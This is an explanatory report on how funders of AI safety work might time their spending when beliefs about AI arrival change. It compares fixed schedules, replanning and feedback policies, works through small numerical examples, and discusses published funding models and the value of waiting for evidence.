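# Fixed schedules, feedback policies and option value when beliefs about AI arrival change

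## The problem: limited resources, an unknown deadline and beliefs that change

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Foundations and individual donors fund much of it, and they can spend their budgets this year or save them for later. Research groups face a similar choice about their staff's time. The choice is hard because the work has an unknown deadline. At some date, called arrival in this report, AI may become capable enough that any later safety work comes too late to matter. Estimates of that date differ by decades, and forecasters keep revising them.

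Cotton-Barratt (2015) described the basic problem in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Extra work on a problem tends to achieve less the more work has already been done on it. Only the people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, while many others will have had time to prepare if it comes late. Work aimed at the early case can therefore be worth more than its probability alone would suggest. He did not think this settled the matter, because building up the field can bring in more work later, and his two simple models gave opposite results.

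Seven years later Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the funder's side of this into a full model. Their milestone for arrival is AGI, artificial general intelligence. A single funder controls all the money earmarked for AI risk, earns a return on whatever stays unspent, and buys two things with the rest: research, and influence over the companies that build AI. Returns diminish within each year. Spending x on research adds to the stock of research in proportion to x^0.3, so doubling a year's spending buys only about 1.23 times as much. Cook's 90 percent range for that exponent runs from 0.1 to 0.6, and he is candid about where his parameter estimates come from: he gave each at least five minutes' thought, "sometimes no more". The funder then maximises

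U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that things go well if it does, and d is a discount for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Q(t) depends on the research and influence the funder has built up by then. Nothing the funder buys afterwards enters it, which is how the deadline bites.

Real deadlines are probably less strict, so treating late work as worthless is a simplification, though a useful one. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, claims only that plans which mature after AI has transformed the world are likely to be badly disrupted. A more serious simplification is that Cook and Corlouer's model fixes p(t) at the start, while funders' beliefs change all the time. The model's only exception is an optional "fire alarm" that reveals the date shortly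 before arrival.

### Timeline beliefs and the news that changes them

A timeline belief is a probability distribution over the arrival date. In the Forethought essay, Ord reads an example off a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast concerns AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It gives a 28 percent chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next term, 13 percent in the one after, and 24 percent later than that.

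The hazard rate is the chance that AI arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. For Kokotajlo, it starts at 28 percent. If AI does not arrive in the current term, the next term's 35 percent is divided by the remaining 72 percent, and the hazard rate rises to 49 percent. If AI does not arrive in that term either, the rate falls to 13 out of 37, or 35 percent.

So the fact that AGI has not yet arrived is itself information, called survival news here. It can raise or lower the hazard rate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has published a guide to Tom Davidson's report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which starts from almost nothing except survival news. If N years have passed without AGI, the textbook rule, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that it arrives next year at 1/(N + 2), so seventy years without AGI would give 1 in 72.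 Under that rule, each further year without AGI lowers the hazard rate, whereas in Kokotajlo's forecast the first term without it raises the rate.

A planner can allow for all survival news in advance. A spending schedule's entry for 2035 takes effect only if AI has not arrived by 2035, so the planner can choose that entry with exactly that case in mind. The fact that AI has not yet arrived is therefore no reason to change the schedule.

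A signal is any other evidence about the date, such as a new model that does a month of an engineer's work unaided, or a year in which much larger training runs bring little improvement. Planners can't write a signal's effect into a schedule because they don't know which signal will come. A consistent planner also can't expect signals to push in a particular direction, because someone who is sure that next year's evidence will bring their median date forward should bring it forward today.

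A signal's value of information is how much the expected result improves when a decision can depend on the signal. If a funder expects 100 units of useful research without a forecast and 104 with it, the forecast is worth 4 units. This value depends on the decision as much as on the evidence. A report that shifted the median arrival date by ten years would be worth nothing to a funder who had already irrevocably committed the whole budget.

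Option value is the extra value of a choice that keeps later choices open when the chooser may learn something before making them. Economists define it precisely in more than one way. For example, a funder that keeps money in the bank can spend it on whichever line of research looks urgent in 2029, which it couldn't do if it had committed the money to one laboratory for ten years. Keeping choices open also depends on having trained researchers to hire. Without them, a funder cannot expand quickly, however much money it has and whatever the evidence shows.

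### Three kinds of planner

A funder who knows all this could plan in three ways.

The simplest policy is a fixed schedule, which sets spending for every future date now and runs until arrival. It is written x(t) because spending depends only on the date. For example, a schedule might set spending at two million dollars this year and three million next year, regardless of what happens in between. Control engineers call this an open-loop policy. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a policy whose action at each date is the same after every possible history of observations.

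A replanner works out the best fixed schedule given its current beliefs, follows it until those beliefs change, and then works out a new one for the remaining money. It chooses each schedule as if its current beliefs will never change.

A feedback policy is a rule, x(t, resources, research, belief), that sets spending at each date based on the money left, the research already done and the planner's current belief about when AI will arrive. For example, if a third of the budget remains in 2029 and the median arrival date is earlier than 2032, the rule might be to spend half of the remaining money that year. The planner chooses the whole rule at the start, knowing that beliefs will change.

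Replanning and following a feedback policy can look much alike from the outside, since spending changes after a signal in both cases. Before the signal, however, a planner with a feedback policy considers how much money, or how many trained people, the later decision will call for, and may spend more or less today as a result. A replanner does not consider this. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) drew this distinction in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, but their terms can be confusing now. They call a controller "feedback" if it uses past measurements without anticipating future ones, which is replanning. Their "closed-loop" controller also allows for future measurements, which is the feedback policy defined above.

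In expectation, the best feedback policy does at least as well as the best fixed schedule. A planner may ignore everything learned along the way, so every fixed schedule is also a feedback policy, and having more policies to choose from cannot make the best one worse. Replanning is a feedback policy too.

Replanning does at least as well as the best fixed schedule, provided the replanner uses the whole distribution of dates. At each review the rest of the old schedule is still available, so the replanner switches only to a plan that looks better. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a chapter of Le Ny's lecture notes on control, gives the formal result. It also warns that someone who replans around a single best guess, as if it were certain, can do worse than someone who sets the best schedule once and never revises it.

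A feedback policy is guaranteed to be no worse than a fixed schedule only when judged by the planner's own beliefs, so a funder who overreacts to every product launch may be better off with a schedule. The guarantee also assumes that changing course costs nothing, which grantees with staff to pay might dispute, and that the planner can find the best rule. Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and their numerical method sometimes misses the optimum even for a fixed schedule.

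The guarantee also doesn't specify how large the gain is. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare use a two-game chess match in which it is large. Suppose timid play draws 90 percent of the time and otherwise loses, bold play wins 45 percent of the time and otherwise loses, and a tied match goes to one last game of bold play. A player who chooses the style for both games beforehand wins the match 42.5 percent of the time at best. A player who turns timid only when ahead wins 53.7 percent of the time, and so becomes the favourite even though the opponent has the edge in every game. This advantage would vanish if the games involved no chance, just as a fixed schedule would lose nothing if the arrival date were certain.

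Anticipating news often adds much less than reacting to it. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated seven versions of a two-period control problem, averaging over 10,000 runs, and compared several methods with the best achievable result. Replanning, which reacts to news but doesn't anticipate it, came within half a percent of the lowest possible cost in five versions and within 5 percent in a sixth. In the seventh, its cost was 37 percent above the lowest possible. The planner's best estimate in that version was that the controls had no effect, so the replanner didn't use them in the first period and learned nothing about them. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed replanning's good results in the other versions partly to the short horizon.

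Maynard-Zhang and colleagues find a similar split over long horizons, in a problem where the planner's actions determine how clear the next observation is. When observations carry little information, no policy beats the best fixed schedule by more than a constant amount, however long the problem runs. When they carry a lot, the advantage over the fixed schedule grows in proportion to the length of the run. At intermediate levels of information, the advantage still grows for a planner who sometimes acts purely to learn, but not for one who treats the current best estimate as the truth.

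The arrival problem differs from these in that most evidence about AI progress reaches a funder whether or not the funder spends anything, so there is less need to act in order to learn. The strength of the evidence and what money can still achieve once the evidence comes in matter more.

### A three-period example

A small worked model helps to check the arguments. Published models can also be fairly coarse. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors set their spending once per decade because a yearly choice would have created too many variables for the software. The model here is coarser still, with only three periods, but a reader can check every number by hand.

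The budget is 1 and earns no interest. Spending x in a period yields √x of research, so it takes four times the money to get twice the research. (The square root corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, towards the top of Cook's range.) Arrival comes at the end of period 2 or at the end of period 3, with equal chance, and the payoff is the research done by then. Research from periods 1 and 2 always counts, while research from period 3 counts half the time. With no signal, the planner therefore maximises

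√x1 + √x2 + ½√x3, subject to x1 + x2 + x3 = 1.

At the best split, an extra unit of money adds the same expected payoff in every period. The marginal return on x is 1/(2√x) in the first two periods and half that in period 3 for the same x. Setting them equal gives √x3 = ½√x1, so period 3 gets a quarter of what each earlier period gets. The shares are therefore 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the expected payoff is 1.500.

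| Plan | Payoff if arrival ends period 2 | Payoff if arrival ends period 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, half, nothing | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| A third in each period | 1.155 | 1.732 | 1.443 |
| 44.4, 44.4 and 11.1 percent | 1.333 | 1.667 | 1.500 |
| Best split with the date known from the start | 1.414 | 1.732 | 1.573 |

The top two rows show what a planner gets by picking one date and treating it as certain. Both do worse than the schedule that allows for both dates, even though that schedule is not the best one for either date.

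In this example, learning that AI has not yet arrived does not change the best schedule. The hazard rate is zero in period 1, 50 percent in period 2 and 100 percent in period 3, so a planner who reaches period 3 knows the arrival date exactly, but the schedule already put all the remaining money into that period. A replanner who reviews the schedule at the start of period 2, with 5/9 of the budget left, finds that the best split of the remainder is still four to one. Without a signal, all three planners therefore spend identically.

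Knowing the date from the start would raise the average value to 1.573, which is 0.073, or about 5 percent, more than the best fixed schedule achieves. No signal about the date could add more than that, so a feedback policy can't gain more than that over the best fixed schedule. A signal that comes after period 1 adds less, because the first period's money has already been spent.

The five percent figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not an estimate for the real problem. With Cook's exponent of 0.3 in place of the square root, the best schedule is flatter (42.2, 42.2 and 15.7 percent) and knowing the date adds only 3.3 percent. Spreading the possible dates further apart makes the gain larger. With the square root and equal chances of arrival at the end of period 2 or period 10, the best schedule is worth 2.000 and knowing the date raises that to 2.288, a gain of 14 percent.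 Ord's 80 percent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, so a wide spread is plausible.

### Four views and two disputed questions

One view is that a well-chosen fixed schedule is enough, because it already allows for every possible arrival date and reacting to news adds little. A second is that planners should hold resources back until the evidence is clearer, because money already spent can't be redirected when the evidence changes. Advocates of spending early reply that only work done now can help if AI comes soon, and that skills and research fields take years to build. A fourth view is that planners should decide in advance how they will respond to new evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a similar approach for regulators, who would cap how fast a technology scales up, under a rule that adjusts the cap as information comes in.

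The disagreement depends on two questions. The first, from economic theory, is whether the prospect of learning more reduces or increases the amount worth spending beforehand. The second, an empirical one, is how much evidence about arrival will come early enough to use.

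## The case that a well-chosen fixed schedule is enough

The simplest of the four views to act on is that a funder should work out one good schedule and keep to it. A funder can hold this view and still expect beliefs about AI arrival to change. A short proof supports the claim that survival news needs no response, but the claim that other news is usually worth less than it seems depends on models that rely on many guesses.

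### Why survival news needs no response

Suppose the funder learns only whether AI has arrived yet, and money and research grow predictably. If AI has not arrived by year t, the funder can have seen only one history, t years without arrival, so a feedback policy gives only one spending amount for that year. The policy therefore produces a single list of yearly amounts, which the funder could have written down at the start. That list is a fixed schedule with the same expected payoff, so no feedback policy can beat the best fixed schedule.

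Replanning doesn't help either. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chances of arrival at the end of each year, and V₁, V₂ and so on the payoffs in each case. Each payoff depends only on what the funder has spent by then. The planner maximises

p₁·V₁ + p₂·V₂ + p₃·V₃ + …

After two years without arrival, the first two terms of the sum drop out, and the remaining probabilities all grow by the same factor so that they again add up to one. Multiplying a sum by a constant doesn't change which plan makes it largest, so the best plan for the remaining years is the one already in the schedule.

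Solving the three-period example backwards, the usual way to find a feedback policy, confirms this. In period 3 the planner spends whatever is left. In period 2, with m left, the planner maximises √y + ½√(m − y), and the best y is 80 percent of m. The money left after period 1 is therefore worth 1.118√m. In period 1 the planner maximises √x + 1.118√(1 − x), and the best x is 4/9. The resulting rule is to spend 4/9 of the budget, then 80 percent of the remainder, then everything left, which is exactly the best fixed schedule.

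*Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (Andrews and Vladimirsky, 2013) gives a general version for any process that runs predictably until a random end. If the process stops with probability p after each step, its expected cost equals the cost of a process that never stops, in which each step counts only (1 − p) times as much as the one before. Any cost due at the end becomes a small added cost at every step. This replaces the risk of stopping with a discount rate and leaves nothing random, so the best path chosen in advance also satisfies the equation for the best feedback policy. The paper keeps p constant for simplicity, but the same method works when p depends on the state of the process. This covers a hazard rate that changes over time if the state includes the calendar year.

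The result holds even if safety work delays arrival, since the funder still sees only one possible history, but it requires predictable finances. If the funder's investments may halve in value, there is more than one possible history, and a schedule of fixed dollar amounts can't adjust to the one that occurs. In the three-period example, a schedule of percentages can, because 80 percent is the right share of whatever money remains. Fixed percentages no longer suffice in models where the best share depends on the funder's wealth.

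### Survival news can raise or lower the hazard rate

The result holds even when survival news is strong. A few years without an arrival can raise or lower the hazard rate a great deal.

A funder who thinks arrival is equally likely in each of the next ten years starts with a hazard rate of 10 percent a year. After five years without arrival, only five possible years remain, so the hazard rate rises to 20 percent. Another funder thinks the hazard rate is constant but doesn't know its value, and represents that uncertainty with a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate parameter 10 years. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate parameter, so this funder also starts at 10 percent a year. Each year without arrival adds one year to the rate parameter, so after five the mean hazard rate falls to 1/15, or 6.7 percent.

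Davidson's framework, as Epoch AI explains it, is the year-by-year counterpart of the gamma example. The user picks a chance of success for the first year and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly further failures lower the estimate. The shape parameter of the gamma distribution plays the same role. With shape 4 and rate 40, the funder still starts at 10 percent, but five quiet years lower the mean only to 8.9 percent.

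A funder can also become less confident that AI will arrive at all while thinking it more likely to arrive next year. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a geneticist whose dean had said he might call between 10 and 11 in the morning. By half past ten, the geneticist increasingly doubted that the dean would call, but he was also more nervous about putting the next bottle of flies to sleep in case the phone interrupted him. Both reactions were right, because the chance of any call had fallen while the chance of a call in the next few minutes had risen. The same arithmetic applies to a funder who sees an 80 percent chance that AI will arrive within ten years, spread evenly over those years. After five years without AI, the chance that it arrives in the remaining five has fallen from 80 to 67 percent, while the chance that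 it arrives in the next year has risen from 8 to 13 percent.

These beliefs call for very different spending, but the funder can plan all of it on the first day. Suppose research is proportional to the square root of spending, money earns no interest, and the payoff is the research done by the time AI arrives. Each year's spending should then be proportional to the square of the chance that AI has still not arrived when the year begins. The funder with the uniform belief spends 26 percent of the budget in the first year and 45 percent of what remains in the sixth. The funder with the gamma belief spends 9.5 percent in the first year and 6.4 percent of what remains in the sixth. Both are following schedules they wrote at the start, although to an outsider, five years without AI would seem to have alarmed the first funder and reassured the second.

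### Cook and Corlouer's model, step by step

Working out a schedule for real money takes a model of what the money buys. Cook and Corlouer track three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. Money grows with interest and falls with spending:

dM/dt = r(t)·M − x_R − x_I

Here x_R is spending on research and x_I is spending on influence. The stock starts at 4,000 million dollars. The growth rate r starts at 20 percent a year, based on the growth of the whole community's funds, and falls towards 8.5 percent, roughly the historical return on shares.

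With Cook's best guesses filled in, the other two stocks follow

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

dI/dt = c(t)·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

Research goes out of date slowly, by about 3 percent a year, while influence loses half its value in under three years. Having influence makes it easier to gain more, hence the factor I^0.3, but competition makes influence more expensive. Cook puts c(t), the amount of influence a unit of spending buys compared with 2015, at 0.6 in 2022 and falling towards 0.02.

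The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets the relative importance of research, and ρ sets how easily one stock can substitute for the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at very negative values the scarcer one limits the result. Cook chose 0.3, reasoning that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without some influence over AI developers.

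Preparedness then determines the chance that things go well if AGI arrives:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

This is a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance of success is 50 percent, and l is the steepness. In the medium-difficulty case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 10 percent chance of going well. The funder's objective is the integral given in the first section, with the discount d set at 2 percent a year.

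To find the best schedule, Cook and Corlouer use optimal control theory. They give each stock a price at every date, written v_M, v_R and v_I, equal to the gain in the objective from having one more unit of that stock. The prices enter an expression called the Hamiltonian:

H = p(t)·Q·e^(−dt) + v_M·dM/dt + v_R·dR/dt + v_I·dI/dt

The first term is the payoff if AGI arrives at that moment. The others are the value of the changes in what the funder holds. On the best schedule, no small shift in spending can raise H, so

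∂H/∂x_R = 0 and ∂H/∂x_I = 0

In words, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved must all be worth the same. The prices themselves change according to

dv_M/dt = −∂H/∂M, dv_R/dt = −∂H/∂R, dv_I/dt = −∂H/∂I

For money, this gives dv_M/dt = −r·v_M. The value of a dollar in hand falls at the rate of interest, because a dollar held earlier has more time to grow. (The published appendix mistakenly omits the minus signs from these equations and the "1/" from the logistic curve.) The stocks start at known levels. At the end of the planning horizon, the money has run out and additional research or influence has no value, because no time remains for it to help. A numerical solver looks for paths that satisfy both the starting and ending conditions.

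The table gives the resulting average yearly spending for 2022–2030 as a share of capital. The figures in brackets are the gain in the objective over a simple rule of indefinitely spending 2 percent of capital a year on research and 2 percent on influence. The spending figures are approximate, and those for the hard cases vary somewhat within Cook and Corlouer's text.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
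|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (gain 18.4%) | 15% (gain 11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39.3%) | 12% (gain 14.9%) | 10% (gain 12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12.3%) | 8% (gain 5.9%) | 5% (gain 1.6%) |

Later arrival means slower spending in every row. A harder problem calls for faster spending with a 2030 median, but slower spending with a 2040 or 2050 median. The shape of the success curve is probably the reason. A funder far down on the flat part gains little from a bit more preparedness, so it may do better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. Cook and Corlouer find the same pattern when they vary the budget. A funder with ten times the money spends a larger share of it each year, and a funder with a tenth of the money saves more.

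The optimal schedule usually scores only 5 to 15 percent higher than a slightly better simple rule, which is to spend exactly what the fund earns each year. At the best-guess inputs, the optimal schedule scores 0.317 on the objective, a discounted chance of success, so a relative gain of 15 percent is about four percentage points. Halving the starting money would lower the score by about ten points. Timing matters in this model, but a funder who follows a sensible rule of thumb already gets most of the benefit of good timing.

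These results depend on forecasts and fortunes from 2022. In October of that year, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2040. Cook based the $4 billion on community wealth that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune collapsed within weeks of publication. The model is still useful for comparing policies, but the table is too dated to use for setting this year's grant budget.

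### Simpler schedules and later models

A schedule that is optimal for one exact set of inputs might be bad for a slightly different set. In November 2022 Cook added an appendix that addresses part of this problem. He drew nearly all the inputs, including investment returns, at random from distributions and looked for simple schedules that did well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent of capital a year. Among schedules with one change of rate in 2030, the best spent about 8 percent a year before the change and 6 percent after. The simulations used few samples. They also allowed some last-minute spending once AGI was clearly near, and Cook expected the best rates to be higher without it. Even so, both schedules had higher rates than the 3 percent or less that he and Corlouer estimated the community was spending.

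The once-a-decade model in Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives slower spending schedules. Nobody in the model knows how much research will be enough, and if the research done turns out to be enough, the donors' payoff is the logarithm of the money they have left after AGI. With a median arrival date ten years away, the best schedule spends 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent a year after that if AGI has not come. With a median around 2050, spending peaks at 3 percent a year. With a median a century away, the best schedule spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year.

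Leftover money has value in Dickens's model but not in Cook and Corlouer's, which partly explains the gap. In an earlier version of his model, leftover money had no value and the schedule used a much larger share of the budget each decade. The drop after the first decade comes partly from his log-normal distribution for the arrival date, under which the expected remaining wait grows the longer AI takes to arrive. The planner includes this drop in the schedule from the start, although it looks like a response to a decade without AI's arrival.

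MichaelDickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, later built a simpler model for his own charitable fund. If he knew the date of the singularity, he would give the same amount every year until then. Since he doesn't, he divides the money among the possible dates according to their probabilities and spreads each part evenly over the years until its date. If the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, he gives 15 percent of the starting money in each of the first five years and 5 percent in each of the next five. With a median of seven years (2033), he would give around 20 percent at first and less each year afterward.

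He advises recalculating before each donation, since the distribution changes as time passes without a singularity. This doesn't contradict the proof above, which is about the best schedule for a stated objective. His rule is a rule of thumb with no stated objective. In the two-date example, recalculating changes the plan even though he learns nothing he couldn't have foreseen. After the first year he has 85 percent left and either four or nine years to go, so the formula now gives 15.3 percent instead of 15. If he recalculates every year, he gives 21 percent in the fifth year and has only 15 percent left for the last five years, instead of the 25 percent he would have had under the original plan. A donor who uses a rule like this should either keep to the first schedule or work out what the schedule is meant to maximise.

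### How much correct timelines are worth

So far the only news has been survival news. To defend a fixed schedule against other evidence, one has to show that ignoring the evidence loses little value. Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate this loss in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. He compared a short-timelines belief, with a median of 2027, and a medium-timelines belief, with a median of 2039. He then estimated how much a funder certain of one belief would gain, judged by the new belief, from becoming certain of the other and switching to the matching schedule.

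In the main model, at medium difficulty, the gain was 20 percent in one direction and 35 percent in the other. In Cook's alternate model, where a community builds up capacity, such as skills and trust, and then uses it up in a "crunch" of direct work, the gains were 18 and 45 percent. Cook is inconsistent about which direction is worth more. In his summary, the larger gain goes to a funder who moves from medium to short timelines, but in his analysis, people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain.

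Gains of that size measure how much a planner loses by being certain and wrong. A funder who plans with the whole distribution never loses that much, so the gains are a weaker argument against committing to a schedule than they seem. In the three-period example, a planner who was sure of late arrival and learns at the start that arrival will be early raises the payoff from 1.155 to 1.414, a gain of 22 percent. A planner who was sure of early arrival and learns that it will be late also gains 22 percent. A planner who started from even odds and chose the best schedule for them gains 6 percent from learning that arrival will be early and 4 percent from learning that it will be late.

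Most news also changes beliefs much less than a switch from one certainty to another. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's credence in short timelines changed by less than 10 percentage points. One reason is that such changes barely alter the forecast. Even an increase from 50 to 75 percent credence in the short-timelines view moves the median only from 2030 to 2028.

The deeper reason is a general fact about optimal plans. At the best plan, a tiny change in spending neither helps nor hurts, because if it helped, the plan would not have been the best. For a plan that differs from the best one by a small amount δ, the expected payoff is therefore approximately

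U(x* + δ) ≈ U(x*) − ½·k·δ²

where x* is the best plan and k measures how sharply the payoff curves there. A small change in belief moves the best plan by a small amount, and a funder who sticks with the old plan loses something proportional to the square of that amount. In the three-period example, suppose the chance of late arrival rises from 50 to 55 percent and the planner keeps the old schedule. The loss is 0.05 percent. If the chance rises to 60 percent the loss is 0.19 percent, and at 70 percent it is 0.72 percent. Each doubling of the error roughly quadruples the cost.

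This protects a funder against small errors but not against a long series of them in the same direction. Ten successive 5-point shifts towards late arrival would make the funder certain of it, and the old schedule would then lose 3.8 percent, about eighty times the loss from one shift. But a funder with consistent beliefs can't expect such a series, because the next shift is as likely to cancel the last one as to add to it. After ten independent 5-point shifts, the typical distance from the starting belief is about 16 points, and the expected loss is around half a percent. A funder who checks the schedule every few years would lose very little compared with one who adjusts it every month.

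The argument also depends on the best plan changing smoothly as beliefs change. Cook noticed that in his main model a small rise in credence in short timelines can sometimes push spending heavily towards the present. When two quite different plans are almost equally good, a small shift in belief can change which one is better. Beyond that point, the loss from keeping the old plan grows in proportion to the change in belief rather than to its square. The loss still starts from zero, but a smaller change in belief is enough to make it matter.

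*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar pattern for a different kind of uncertainty. It models a regulator who decides how an AI lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The danger is concentrated in a "takeoff period", which lasts 18 months if the lab proceeds at full speed, and in the main scenario the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. The regulator must choose one constant division before learning how safety research works. For each of 13 possibilities for how it works, Gan compares the outcome with that of a regulator who knew which one was true and chose from the same set of divisions.

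In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also advance capabilities, committing early raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points at the standard settings. The possible answers change how much risk each division removes, but hardly change which division is best. In the remaining cases, safety research also speeds up capabilities. This changes what must be given up for each division, so an informed regulator could choose more safety work. Committing early then raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.2 to 10.7 percentage points across twelve variants of the model.

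The shape of the plan also matters. At the baseline budget, with customers giving up the extra computing power, the best constant division leaves a 57.7 percent chance of catastrophe. The best twelve-stage plan, set entirely in advance with most of the safety work early, lowers that by 6.7 percentage points, to 51.0 percent. In ten of the 13 cases, by contrast, learning how safety research works would have gained almost nothing over the constant plan. Gan did not test noisy evidence or rules that respond to it, and the uncertainty is not about the arrival date. Still, the results suggest that a commitment is safe when the funder expects to learn how effective the work is, but not that the choices themselves have become much cheaper or more expensive.

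### Objections and replies

Several of these results come from models with a single funder. A donor who controls a tenth of the money must consider how the others will respond. If they cut their own spending whenever this donor spends early, the early money achieves less than the model implies. The problem then becomes a game between donors, which is very hard to solve once it includes realistic detail. However, donors who share a goal may behave roughly like one funder. The single-funder assumption was close to true in 2022, since Cook and Corlouer supposed that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had supplied two-thirds of all the spending. It becomes less true as more donors arrive. Peter McCluskey, commenting on MichaelDickens's model, wrote that his own donations depend heavily on his expectation that other people will give more later. A schedule can allow for growth that everyone expects.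 Cook and Corlouer tried adding a predictable inflow from new donors and doubted that it would change their advice much. Unpredictable growth is a signal like any other, and the equivalence result doesn't cover it.

A related difficulty is that Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out most of other people's research, so the funder's own spending produces nearly all the progress. They think this is probably the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. They argue that the omission is harmless if outsiders do little safety research, and that the funder's schedule hardly matters if outsiders do a lot. Their argument doesn't cover a funder whose contribution is useful but not decisive.

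The model also holds the returns to spending constant over time. Cook and Corlouer concede that funders in 2022 had too few people to vet grants and too few large projects worth funding, so a sudden increase in spending would have had sharply diminishing returns. They expected this to ease as grantmakers seeded new projects. If the improvement is predictable, the equations can include it as an exponent that changes over time. If it depends on how fast the funder has been growing, the model must track another stock, but the solution is still a fixed schedule.

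Guessed inputs are harder to defend. Estimates of the return on savings alone vary widely. Cook starts at 20 percent a year. MichaelDickens generally assumes 5 percent after inflation, while a reader of his 2026 post thought 50 to 100 percent reasonable for funds that bet on AI. The advice to spend more than 3 percent holds across a wide range of inputs drawn at random from Cook's distributions, but Cook guessed the distributions too. The optional fire alarm also has a fault. Cook represents worse returns after the alarm by lowering the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. If the funder spends 800 million dollars a year, this cuts yearly output from 7.4 to 1.4, as intended, when money is counted in millions, but raises it slightly, from 0.94 to 0.99, when money is counted in billions. The value of spending after the alarm therefore depends on the unit of money. This doesn't affect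 the table above, because those results assume no alarm.

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast conversation, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss why AGI shouldn't be a hard deadline for spending, and the case for spending most philanthropic money during the rapid progress that follows. If they are right, schedules that run down to zero before arrival spend too fast. A schedule can still be fixed in advance if its objective counts money left at arrival towards the payoff, as Dickens's earlier model does. The proof that survival news needs no response still holds with this change.

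Cook and Corlouer's model contains no signals apart from the fire alarm, so it can't show that responding to signals is a waste of effort. A defender of fixed schedules can grant this and still point out that a signal is worth waiting for only if it moves beliefs by well over ten points and comes while a good part of the money is still unspent. Even then, a funder can draw up a new schedule on the day the signal comes, without having kept any money back for it. This view therefore allows an occasional revision after a large surprise, but rejects changing this year's budget because a surprise might come.

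## The case for holding resources back until the evidence is clearer

A funder can revise its schedule as soon as new evidence arrives, but only for the money it still has. People who favour reserves therefore argue that when a decision can't be undone and more evidence is coming, waiting has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out.

### The economics of waiting for news

The argument comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a tract of wild land that its owner could develop now or later but never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

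Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates Arrow and Fisher's result for two periods. The owner doesn't yet know what the wild land will be worth in the second period, but will find out before the second decision. Suppose development looks better on average in that period. An owner who ignores the coming news then develops at once if there is any gain from doing so in the first period. An owner who allows for the news develops at once only if

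V₁ > a·(1 − π)·L

Here V₁ is the first-period gain from developing, and π is the chance that the news will favour development. L is the owner's loss if the news is unfavourable and the land is already built on, and a is the factor that discounts that loss to its present value. The right-hand side is therefore the expected loss from developing too early. The same terms apply to a safety budget.

| Term | For the landowner | For a safety funder |
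|---|---|---|
| Irreversible act | Building on the land | Committing money to one line of work |
| V₁ | Extra income from building now | Benefit of starting the work now, less the return the money would have earned |
| News | What wild land turns out to be worth | Evidence about when AI will arrive or which work matters |
| 1 − π | Chance that the land was worth more wild | Chance that the money was needed elsewhere |
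| L | How much more it was worth | How much more the money would have achieved there |

Suppose a funder is considering endowing a laboratory for ten years. Starting this year instead of next brings 3 extra units of benefit. Next year's evidence is equally likely to show that the laboratory beats the best alternative by 9 units, because AI is far off, or falls short of it by 8 units, because AI is close. On average, endowing the laboratory now is worth 3 + 4.5 − 4 = 3.5 units more than the alternative, so it looks worthwhile in an ordinary analysis. But a funder who waits a year gives up the 3 units and then endows the laboratory only if the evidence supports it, which is worth 4.5 units on average, 1 more than endowing it now. The inequality gives the same answer, since the expected regret is half of 8, or 4, which exceeds the 3 units gained by starting now.

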